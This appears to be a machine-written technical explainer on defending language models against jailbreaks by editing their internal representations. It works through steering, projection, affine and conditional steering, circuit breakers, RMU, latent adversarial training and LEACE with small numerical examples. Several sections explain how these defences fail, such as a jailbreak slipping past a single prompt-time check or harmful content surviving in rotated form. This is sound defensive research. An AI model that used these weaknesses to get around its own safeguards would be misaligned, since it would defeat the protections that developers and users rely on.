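# Erasing harmful concepts from a language model's representations as a defence against jailbreaks

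## What a harmful concept is inside a language model, and what erasing it could mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train the models they offer to the public to decline requests for harmful help, but some users get round that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many defences work on text, either by filtering prompts or replies or by giving the model more examples of refusing. Others work on the numbers that the model computes between prompt and reply. Researchers look for the numbers that correspond to harm, then shift them, delete part of them, or retrain the model so that it computes different ones. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as erasing harmful concepts. That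 phrase can mean at least three things, and a defence can achieve one of them without achieving the others.

### Tokens, layers and representations

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design. Each layer keeps the vector x that it receives and adds two things to it:

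x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

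The vector at a given token and layer is called a representation (also an activation or hidden state). Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a request can hold information about the whole request. Researchers studying how a model has processed a request therefore usually look at or near that token.

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned from an enormous body of text that includes harmful material. Developers train it on examples where the right reply to a harmful request is some version of "I cannot help with that".

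### A concept as a direction

Researchers have to infer how a model represents harmfulness, because nobody programs that representation in. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the representations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 prompts of each kind. An example with four prompts and two-coordinate representations is enough to show the method.

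| Prompt | Representation | Score along the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful A | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Harmful B | (8, 4) | 8.0 |
| Harmless A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Harmless B | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

The harmful prompts average (5, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). This is the concept direction, a direction in representation space along which a property, here harmfulness, varies. A prompt's score is its projection on that direction, 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. A new prompt at (4, 3) scores 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The two groups' average scores are 6.2 and 1.2, with a midpoint of 3.7, so the new prompt falls on the harmful side.

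A linear probe does a similar job but learns its weights from labelled examples. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on four fifths of 8,960 texts that people had marked as toxic or not, then measured accuracy on the rest. A classifier's decision boundary is where its output switches from one label to the other. For a linear probe the boundary is flat; in the example above, a cut-off at the midpoint gives the line 3x + 4y = 18.5. The boundary between what a model treats as harmful and as harmless may curve, in which case no single direction describes it.

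A probe that succeeds shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it.

### How researchers score a defence

If someone computes a harmfulness direction from short, blunt requests, other such requests are in-distribution because they resemble the data used to build the defence. Putting one of these requests inside a long role-play, or translating it into another language, makes it out-of-distribution (OOD) if that data contained nothing similar. Jailbreaks matter mostly as OOD prompts, because attackers can keep inventing new forms.

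The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a response judged harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured it on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, with a second model as judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had only refusal training, gave harmful answers to 12.4% of requests made directly and to 44.5% under an automated attack that needs access to the model's weights.

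A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on attack success rate (ASR) alone, so researchers also count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. A typical test uses a harmless question that contains an alarming word, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

ASR also depends on the attacker. A black-box attacker sees only prompts and replies, while a white-box attacker also has the weights and activations. Either can use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) compare evaluations without adaptive attacks to checking that a lock is engaged without trying to pick it.

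### Three meanings of erasure

In the strict sense, erasing a concept means that a classifier can no longer find it in the representation. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) defines concept erasure as removing a target concept from a representation while preserving the other information there, and adds that this is hard when the target is correlated with other concepts. Harmfulness is surely correlated with chemistry, medicine, computer security and crime fiction.

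The most common formal standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the property better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that this holds exactly when the groups have the same average. In the four-prompt example above, deleting each prompt's score along the harmfulness direction leaves one number per prompt, its position at right angles to that direction. These numbers are −0.8 and 4.0 for the harmful prompts and 1.0 and 2.2 for the harmless ones, so both pairs average 1.6. A linear probe fitted in the usual way, with a penalty for confident mistakes, now gives every prompt a 50% chance of being harmful. The guarantee covers only the average penalty, so a cut-off at 3 would still sort three of the four prompts correctly. A classifier that measures distance from 1.6 separates all four, because the harmful prompts lie 2.4 away and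 the harmless ones only 0.6. A claim that harmfulness "can no longer be read" therefore means little without knowing which classifiers were tested.

Output suppression means that the model stops producing the harmful text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes it from removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. A method that acts inside the model may still only suppress the text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, points out that a method can suppress an answer by changing the input, the hidden state or the output.

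Removing knowledge is a more demanding goal. Shankar and colleagues use the term "true forgetting" only for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar test to "unlearning" and require a precisely specified set of training data to forget. Harmful concepts are not defined by such a set. If a developer wants a model to forget bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a policy question that no deletion procedure can settle.

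Each of the three can hold without the other two. Take a request for a fraudulent e-mail in a bank's name.

Concept erasure alone might delete only the signal that marks the request as harmful. The model would still represent the bank, the tone and the format, and could still write letters, so nothing would stop it from writing the e-mail.

An ordinary model that refuses harmful requests achieves only suppression. It declines the request, but its representations still contain the signal of harm and its parameters still contain the skill needed to fulfil it, which a jailbreak may reach.

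*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is an example of removing knowledge alone. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text on dual-use biology out of the training data. The models lacked the hazardous knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it, so harmful output remained possible for anyone who had the missing facts. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also still represent a request about it as harmful. A person who knows no virology can usually tell that a question about spreading a disease is alarming, and a probe might find the same distinction in a model that lacks this knowledge too.

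### Why a model needs some representation of harm

Yang and colleagues want an intervention to stop the representations from encoding harmful concepts while preserving the model's benign abilities. They expect the first goal to make the model robust to jailbreaks, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, though taken literally it would have a different effect.

If an eraser made the representations at one layer, at every token, completely independent of whether the request is harmful, the reply would be independent of it too, because later layers compute only from those representations. The model would have to refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, so one that refused 95% of harmful requests would also refuse 95% of harmless ones. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, applies the same logic to fairness: a model can use a concept only if its hidden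 states carry information about it, so removing that information limits how much the model can use the concept. This helps when the concept is gender and the task is hiring, but erasing the concept of harm removes the information a model needs to decide which requests to refuse.

Linear guardedness is a weaker form of erasure, because later layers are nonlinear and might recover what a linear probe cannot. The damage a partial erasure does then depends on how closely refusal follows the representation of harm, which seems to vary between models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of users' instructions and added it to the representations of harmless requests. When they added it at the most effective layer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 94% of these requests. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness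 direction caused far fewer refusals than a separate refusal direction did. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports similar variation across four models. Refusal depended causally on a harm signal in one model, correlated with it in a second and followed broader moral content in a third, while the results for the fourth were unclear.

A harm signal is also not enough to make a model refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that many harmful requests Llama-2 accepted still registered as harmful in its representations. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to stop the harm signal from triggering refusal, and erasing the signal would not fix that.

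Work on toxic language suggests the same thing, although insults are a narrower matter than dangerous instructions. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models trained on the data most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Li and colleagues added posts from the forum 4chan to the training data of one-billion-parameter models. This made toxicity easier for linear probes to detect, and the models wrote more toxic text without steering. When the researchers steered the representations away from toxicity, however, the models trained on more 4chan data wrote less toxic text, up to a point, because their clearer representation of toxicity was easier to steer.

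Erasing a harmful concept makes sense as a defence only if it removes the content of a harmful answer, or the model's ability to continue one, while preserving the signal that a request is harmful. Zou and colleagues in effect made this choice. Their training method, representation rerouting, targets the internal states behind harmful responses, and for Llama-3 they included refusals among the behaviour to preserve.

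### Why researchers hoped to stop unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues also made the original case for working on representations. Adversarial training, an older approach, trains the model to resist known attacks, which leaves it exposed to unknown ones. People can ask for the same harmful help in countless ways, whether plainly, in disguise or in another language, but the help itself varies much less. Whatever the prompt, the model has to reach internal states from which it can write each step of the instructions. If a defence blocks those states, the wording of the request no longer matters. On this view, a developer needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs and can ignore the endless inputs that might lead to them.

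The length of an answer also helps the defender. A filter on prompts makes one decision, so a single mistake lets the attack through. A harmful reply takes many tokens, and Zou and colleagues argue that the attacker must keep control at every step, which gives the defence many chances to interrupt.

This argument depends on the internal states being alike across attacks. Zou and colleagues say that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicited it, but the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this. Attention feeds earlier text into every later vector, so the states that produce a harmful sentence can also carry traces of the role-play or foreign language that came before it. A defence built from a few kinds of prompt should carry over to others if these traces are faint, but if they are strong, the same harmful sentence could arise from states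 that the defence did not alter.

The training data also needs to cover the harmful outputs. Zou and colleagues trained separate models, each on a single category of harm, and found that protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over better than training on cybercrime.

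## How representations are changed: steering, projection and retraining

Methods for changing representations differ in how much of the model they modify. The lightest methods alter the representation vectors while the model runs, without changing its weights. Others train a small add-on that alters the vectors. The most thorough methods retrain the weights so that the model itself computes different vectors.

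Methods that go equally deep can have different effects on the harm signal. A method may erase the signal, redirect harmful representations to where later layers cannot use them, or amplify either the signal or the refusal that normally follows from it. Only erasing the signal is properly called "concept erasure", and most methods researchers use as defences do something else.

### Edits made while the model runs

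Additive steering pushes a representation along a direction:

h′ = h + εv

Here h is the representation at some layer and token, and h′ is the vector that replaces it as input to the next layer. The vector v is a concept direction with as many coordinates as h. The size of ε sets how far h is pushed along v, and its sign sets which way.

Steering with ε = 2 moves the prompt at (4, 3) from the earlier example to (5.2, 4.6), which raises its score along the harmfulness direction (0.6, 0.8) from 4.8 to 6.8. Every other prompt's score also rises by 2, so the gap between harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, and a new linear probe at that layer would separate them as well as before. Additive steering therefore doesn't erase the concept, but it changes the model's behaviour because the later layers, which are unchanged, receive a representation with a higher score.

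When the aim is safety, v is usually a refusal direction. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) computes one from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant reply. It averages the representations over the opening words and then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The strength ε has to be tuned, because steering may have no effect if ε is too small and can make the text incoherent if it is too large.

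Some methods rotate the vector instead of adding to it, and a pure rotation doesn't change its length. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one of these methods, Angular Steering, as a rotation within a plane. In *Concept Enhancement Engineering*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use rotation to protect language models that control robots. They rotate the models' representations towards a pattern extracted from their responses to harmful requests in seven languages.

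Projection deletes the part of a representation that lies along v:

h′ = h − vvᵀh

In this formula v must have length 1. The product vᵀh is the prompt's score, and multiplying v by it gives the part to delete. For the prompt at (4, 3) this part is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting it leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has a score of zero. All prompts now score zero, so projection erases the signal along v, but other classifiers may still detect the concept. LEACE is a more careful linear eraser that has a closed-form solution and disturbs the representation as little as possible. Later layers can write the direction back in, so researchers commonly repeat the projection across many layers.

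Projecting out the direction v helps as a defence only if the model needs the information along v to produce a harmful answer but can refuse without it. If refusal depends on v, deleting it makes the model refuse less.

There is also a problem with the value zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that a score of zero need not mean that a behaviour is absent, since typical representations often lie far from the origin. In the four-prompt example, the harmless prompts average 1.2. Projection sends every prompt to a level that is unusual even for harmless text, and the later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Their alternative, affine concept editing (ACE), deletes the component and then restores a level of the user's choosing:

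h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

The vector r⁺ is the average representation of examples that show the behaviour, here refusal, and r⁻ is the average for examples that do not. Their difference is r = r⁺ − r⁻. The operation proj takes the part of a vector that lies along r. The number α sets the new level, where 0 is the average for examples without the behaviour and 1 is the average for examples with it.

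If the harmful and harmless prompts of the example play these two roles, r is (3, 4) and r⁻ is (2, 0), whose part along r is (0.72, 0.96). With α = 0, the prompt at (4, 3) moves to (1.84, 0.12) and scores 1.2, the harmless average. With α = 1, it moves to (4.84, 4.12) and scores 6.2, the harmful average. Every other prompt gets the same score for a given α, because ACE erases each prompt's own score, as projection does, and replaces it with a constant.

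Marshall and colleagues want steering to be "standardized", meaning that the setting, α, alone fixes the model's behaviour, whatever the prompt. But a defence against jailbreaks needs the behaviour to depend on whether the prompt is harmful, so with ACE, something outside the formula would have to choose α for each prompt.

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues propose, supplies such a choice by testing the representation first:

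h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The behaviour vector v is the refusal direction, and α is now the steering strength. The condition vector c is a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, f returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0, so steering is applied either at full strength or not at all.

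Lee and colleagues compute c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt. A search then picks the layer, the threshold and whether to apply the push above or below the threshold. Comparing h with its own projection measures how closely h lines up with either c or its opposite, so harmful prompts can have the lower values. Hermes 2 Pro, for example, is made to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category, which could confine a medical assistant to medical questions.

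Cosine similarity ignores length, and this can matter. In the four-prompt example, harmful B at (8, 4) and harmless A at (2, 1) lie on the same line from the origin. Both have a cosine of 0.89 with the harmfulness direction, so no threshold can separate them, although their scores are 8.0 and 2.0. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a nonlinear function, which makes length count for a little.)

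CAST detects the harm signal and strengthens refusal in response, but leaves the signal intact. It works much like a filter on prompts. Lee and colleagues write that generated text could also trigger the steering, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that their implementation runs the test only while the model processes the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that once the steering is on, it stays on for the entire reply. If a jailbreak evades this one test, CAST does nothing more to stop it, and the defender loses the advantage that Zou and colleagues saw in long replies.

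### Small trained edits

In all of these methods a person chooses the direction, usually by comparing averages, and hopes that it is the right one. Representation fine-tuning, from the paper *ReFT* (2024), learns the edit from examples while the model's own weights stay frozen. Its main version computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R has a few rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and Rh lists the scores of the representation h along those directions. The matrix W and the vector b are trained along with R, and Wh + b gives the new scores. Multiplying the change in scores, Wh + b − Rh, by Rᵀ gives the change to h. The part of h at right angles to the rows of R stays the same.

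ReFT's formula comes from a technique for testing what a representation encodes. Researchers run the model on two inputs and replace some coordinates of one input's representation with those of the other. ReFT also replaces coordinates, but it learns the new values instead of copying them from a second input.

When R has a single row, vᵀ, the three simpler edits are special cases of ReFT. Setting W and b to zero gives projection, setting W = R and b = ε gives additive steering, and setting W to zero and b to a fixed value gives ACE. In ReFT, the new score can also depend on the rest of the representation, so a trained edit could raise the refusal score of some prompts and barely change the scores of others. This requires more parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that four directions are often enough, which for a representation of 4,096 coordinates means about 33,000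 trained numbers, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

Training adjusts R, W and b to make the desired reply more probable, and for safety the desired reply to a harmful prompt is a refusal. Erasing harmfulness in the linear sense would require R to cover the direction in which the harmful and harmless averages differ, and the new scores to have equal averages for both groups. The training objective requires neither, because it measures only how probable the desired reply is. A trained edit could instead amplify the difference, since a clearer signal of harm makes it easier to refuse the right prompts.

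LoFiT, which Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, developed for truthfulness and reasoning tasks, edits a smaller unit. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each producing a short vector of its own before the model combines them. LoFiT adds a trained offset to some of these vectors:

z′ = z + v

Here z is the output of one head at one token, and v is that head's offset, which is the same at every token. To choose the heads, Yin and colleagues first give each one a set of trainable scaling factors, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small. They then select the heads whose factors grew most, discard the factors and train the offsets. In Llama-2-7B they selected 32 heads, about 3% of its heads.

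Yang and colleagues treat both ReFT and LoFiT as methods of concept erasure. For LoFiT the algebra says otherwise. Adding one vector to everything leaves the harmful and harmless averages exactly as far apart as they were, so it cannot produce linear guardedness. The later layers are nonlinear and might still merge the groups, but that would be a side effect. LoFiT is additive steering with trained vectors at well-chosen places. If such a defence fails against a jailbreak, the failure says little about what would happen if someone really erased the concept. (Yang and colleagues' own proposal, COCA, keeps these edits but trains on responses that name the harmful concept before refusing.)

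### Representation rerouting, step by step

Retraining changes the model's weights, so nothing extra is needed when the model runs. Representation rerouting (RR), the training method behind the "circuit breakers" of Zou and colleagues, retrains the model using two collections of text.

The harmful set contains harmful requests with harmful replies, which Zou and colleagues obtained from a model without safety training. The retain set contains text whose representations should stay the same: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound alarming and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request in the training text may put it into a refusing state instead of the harmful state that RR has to alter, so Zou and colleagues include some harmful replies with the request removed.

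They keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and add LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices beside the existing weights, to the copy they train. At each step they run both models on a batch from each set and compare the results. For the harmful text the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

The vector h_old is the original model's representation of a piece of harmful text, and h_new is the representation of the same text in the model under training. Their cosine similarity is cos. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the loss falls as the two vectors turn apart and vanishes once they are at right angles or beyond. For the retained text the loss is the distance between the two models' representations:

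L_r = ‖h_old − h_new‖

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the weights change as it goes on:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)  and  c_r = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall scale. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps. At the start, the harmful loss has a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss has a weight of almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training first disrupts the harmful representations, then puts increasing weight on restoring anything else this has changed.

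One update in two dimensions shows how the harmful loss works. Suppose that h_old is (4, 3) and that h_new, partway through training, is (5, 0). Both have length 5, and their cosine is 20/25 = 0.8. The slope of the cosine with respect to h_new is

h_old/(‖h_old‖‖h_new‖) − cos · h_new/‖h_new‖² = (0.16, 0.12) − (0.16, 0) = (0, 0.12)

Raising the second coordinate would raise the cosine, so training lowers it. With a step size of 25, chosen to make the movement visible, h_new goes to (5, −3) and the cosine falls to 0.38. Another update of the same size takes it to about (3.0, −6.4), where the cosine is −0.21. The loss is now zero and the pushing stops. (The example begins partway through because two identical vectors have a cosine of 1, the maximum, where the slope is zero.)

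The vector has also grown, from length 5 to about 7.1. The gradient of the cosine is always perpendicular to h_new, so each step lengthens it. This may partly explain why Zou and colleagues often saw representations grow sharply when circuit breakers took effect, although their loss does not control length.

Real training changes weights that every prompt shares, so moving a harmful representation also moves harmless ones. Suppose the same change moves a harmless representation from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.6). The retain loss is then 0.5 and its gradient is (0.6, −0.8), so in the next update this loss pushes the vector straight back toward (2, 1). The final weights are a compromise between changing harmful representations and preserving harmless ones, which works best when the model already represents the two kinds of text differently.

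Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model to move its representation of each harmful text away from the direction in which the original model represented that text, rather than away from a single harmfulness direction. The loss does not specify where the new representation should point. Zou and colleagues mention a refusal direction as a possible target but leave it to future work. Yang and colleagues observe that a model that reaches a rerouted state may produce nonsense.

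So RR redirects representations without hiding harm from a classifier, and Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect when circuit breakers have taken effect and stop the reply. The loss can also reach zero while the harmful content remains. For example, a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), puts every vector at right angles to its old position. The harmful loss would be zero, but no information would be lost, and the instructions would still be there in rotated form. The model would be protected in that case because its later layers never learned to process rotated vectors. RR places its adapters in layers 0 to 20 and leaves later layers unchanged.

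### A random target, and training under attack

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), came before RR and gives the harmful vectors a definite destination. Its aim is to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, so the text to forget consists of biology papers and material on computer security instead of harmful conversations. The loss is

L = ‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

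Here x_f is text to forget, x_r is text to retain, and u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how much the retained text counts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for the model Zephyr-7B.

An early version of the method computed the difference between the model's representations when told it was a novice in a subject and when told it was an expert, then pushed its representations of hazardous text in the novice direction. RMU instead uses a vector with no particular meaning. *The WMDP Benchmark* uses general encyclopedia articles as the retain text, because text too close to the hazardous subjects risked teaching the model that knowledge again.

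RMU and RR both redirect harmful representations, but if training succeeded completely, only RMU would necessarily remove the differences between them. RR lets each representation move anywhere at right angles to its old position, so two harmful texts can remain as distinct as before. RMU moves them all to the same point. A later layer that received only that point could detect that the text was hazardous but could not distinguish one pathogen from another. Perfect RMU would erase the content and amplify the signal of danger, which is close to what a defence against jailbreaks needs, but only for text that the model represents like the text in the forget set.

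Zou and colleagues say that the length of the fixed target needs extensive tuning. A later variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the length in proportion to that of the original representation (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that pushing a representation in a random direction ignores which of its features carry the hazardous knowledge, even though harmless knowledge may share some of those features.

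Latent adversarial training works differently, because its loss sets no target for the representations. Sheshadri and colleagues look for the small change to a prompt's representation that does most to bring out a harmful reply, then train the model to refuse despite that change. Written as two nested problems, the method is

minimise over θ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where δ minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

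Here x is a harmful prompt, y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful reply. The function f represents the layers before the change, g represents the layers after it, and θ is the weights of both. The loss L is small when the model gives a particular reply a high probability. The vector δ is the change to the representation, and ε is its maximum length.

Each training step first searches for δ with the weights fixed, then updates the weights with δ applied. Sheshadri and colleagues also train on harmless requests, without δ, to keep the model useful. They call the method targeted because the search looks for a δ that elicits a particular harmful reply. An older, untargeted version looked only for a δ that made the desired reply less likely.

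In the four-prompt example, the prompt at (4, 3) scores 4.8 and the cut-off for harm is 3.7, so a change of length 1.1 against the harmfulness direction brings it down to the cut-off. If changes can have length up to ε = 2, the worst one lowers the score to 2.8, and the model has to refuse there as well. Training can achieve this by lowering the cut-off or by changing the earlier layers so that the prompt starts further from harmless ones.

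ε cannot be too large, because harmless A, at (2, 1), is only 2.8 away from (4, 3). With ε at 3, the search could move the harmful prompt exactly onto harmless A, and the later layers would have to produce both a refusal and a compliant answer from the same input. Unless the earlier layers move the two prompts apart, the model must either over-refuse or stay vulnerable.

Sheshadri and colleagues hope that this pressure will remove the mechanisms that produce harmful replies more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning. But the loss rewards only refusal, so a model can satisfy it by responding to fainter signs of harm. Amplification is therefore the most likely of the three possible effects.

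### Which layers and tokens each method reaches

| Method | Layers | Tokens | Effect on the harm signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive steering | One or a few | Usually all | Keeps it; strengthens or weakens the response |
| Projection | Usually many | Usually all | Erases the part along one direction |
| ACE | One, near the middle | All | Erases that part and writes in a fixed level |
| CAST | Test in an early layer, push in chosen layers | Test on the prompt, push on what follows | Keeps it; amplifies refusal |
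| ReFT | Chosen by trial | First and last few of the prompt | Depends on training |
| LoFiT | Selected attention heads | All | Keeps it; shifts the response |
| RR | Loss at 10 and 20, adapters in 0 to 20 | Harmful requests and replies | Redirects harmful text |
| RMU | Loss at one, updates to that layer and the two before it | All of the text to forget | Redirects hazardous text to one point |
| Latent adversarial training | Four, spread through the model | Prompt only, during training | Probably amplifies it |

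Which tokens a method acts on matters most when a reply turns harmful partway through. ReFT edits only the prompt's representations, which affect the reply through attention, and this effect may weaken as the text grows. Latent adversarial training also perturbs only the prompt's representations, but the weights it changes process every token of the reply. RR trains directly on the text of harmful replies, so it can interrupt one that has already begun.

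## What the mathematics of concept erasure guarantees

Projection, ACE and LEACE all delete a part of the representation that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Theorems about such edits establish what information a classifier can still extract afterwards. These theorems are exact, but each covers only a particular class of classifiers and a particular collection of prompts, and a defence against jailbreaks needs a guarantee that covers more of both.

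### LEACE in two dimensions

Let X be the representation of a randomly chosen prompt, and let Z be its label, 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Their covariance is

Σ = E[XZ] − E[X]·E[Z]

where E stands for the average over all prompts. This vector points from the harmless average towards the harmful one, and it is zero exactly when the two averages coincide.

*LEACE* proves that zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness. Zero covariance means that both groups have the same average representation. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average representation, so its average output is then the same for both groups. The usual penalties for wrong predictions are convex, so replacing the predictor's outputs with this average never raises the average penalty. A constant guess can therefore do at least as well as any linear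 predictor. Conversely, if the group averages differ, adding to a constant guess a small linear term along the difference lowers the penalty.

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If Σ is the covariance of the original representation x with the label, then the covariance of the edited representation with the label is PΣ, whatever b is. An affine edit therefore gives linear guardedness exactly when PΣ = 0.

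For the four prompts of the earlier example, Σ is (0.75, 1), a quarter of the difference (3, 4) between the group averages. Each row of P has to be at right angles to it, so each row is a multiple of (4, −3). Every affine edit that guards the label therefore keeps at most one number about a prompt at (x, y), namely t = 4x − 3y. The edits differ only in where they put that number. LEACE puts it where the edited representations end up closest to the originals, as measured by the average squared distance:

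r(x, y) = (3.5, 2) + (t − 8) · (0.235, −0.020)

| Prompt | Original | t | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful A | (2, 4) | −4 | (0.68, 2.24) |
| Harmful B | (8, 4) | 20 | (6.32, 1.76) |
| Harmless A | (2, 1) | 5 | (2.79, 2.06) |
| Harmless B | (2, −1) | 11 | (4.21, 1.94) |

Both groups now average (3.5, 2), and the average squared distance from the originals is 7.0. Plain projection, which sets every harmfulness score to zero, gives 21.9. Setting every score to the overall average of 3.7 gives 8.2. LEACE's distance is smaller still because prompts with a high t also tend to have a high x, so it can use t to restore part of what it deletes.

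For any number of coordinates the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

The matrix W rescales the space so that prompts vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the part along the rescaled covariance WΣ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *LEACE* proves that this edit is still the best even if the squared distance weights some coordinates more than others.

### Guarded is weaker than independent

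An edited representation is statistically independent of harm if its distribution is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Then no classifier of any kind can beat a constant guess. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues restate the LEACE theorem as though zero covariance implied independence, but zero covariance is a much weaker condition.

In a simple example, a representation has two coordinates, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a prompt is harmful when ab = 1. The harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the coordinates have zero covariance with the label. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and multiplying the two coordinates still recovers the label every time.

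The later layers of a language model can do something equivalent. Two neurons in an MLP could compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), whose sum is 2 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at each layer in turn. If a layer wrote this sum into a new coordinate, the next eraser would remove the difference in averages between harmful and harmless prompts. But a and b would remain, because a transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the following layer could compute the sum from them again.

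Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, separate several claims that researchers tend to conflate. Zero covariance in a sample describes averages in that sample. The failure of one trained probe depends on how it was trained and on what data. The claim that every linear classifier fails covers a whole class of probes, and the claim that the representation is independent of the concept is stronger still.

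Nobody knows the true averages, so an eraser has to be fitted to a sample of prompts. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, LEACE's guarantee holds for that sample and does not automatically extend to new data. Suppose a representation has 4,096 coordinates, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages for the two kinds of prompt differ by a vector of length 10. With 128 prompts of each kind, the number Arditi and colleagues used, sampling error adds a random vector of length about 8 to the estimated difference. Projecting out the estimate would leave about 62% of the true difference. This example is invented, and the true difference could be much longer relative to the spread, but sampling error is a good reason to test an eraser on prompts not used to fit it.

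### Why counting deleted directions can mislead

If a linear probe can still detect the concept after one direction is deleted, researchers often delete that probe's direction too, then train another probe and repeat until no probe succeeds. The number of rounds does not reliably measure how many dimensions the model uses to store the concept, because Jin and colleagues prove that the number of rounds can change even if the information in the representation stays the same.

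Their construction uses two independent, normally distributed numbers. S determines the label, so a prompt is harmful when S is positive, and N carries only harmless information. If the representation is (S, N), deleting one direction removes all information about harm. If the representation is instead (S + N, N), it holds the same information, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S. The best linear probe does this with weights 1 and −1. Deleting the direction (1, −1) leaves only the sum of the coordinates, S + 2N, from which a second probe can still classify about 65% of prompts correctly. A second deletion removes the remaining information about harm, but it also removes N, because the representation has only two dimensions.

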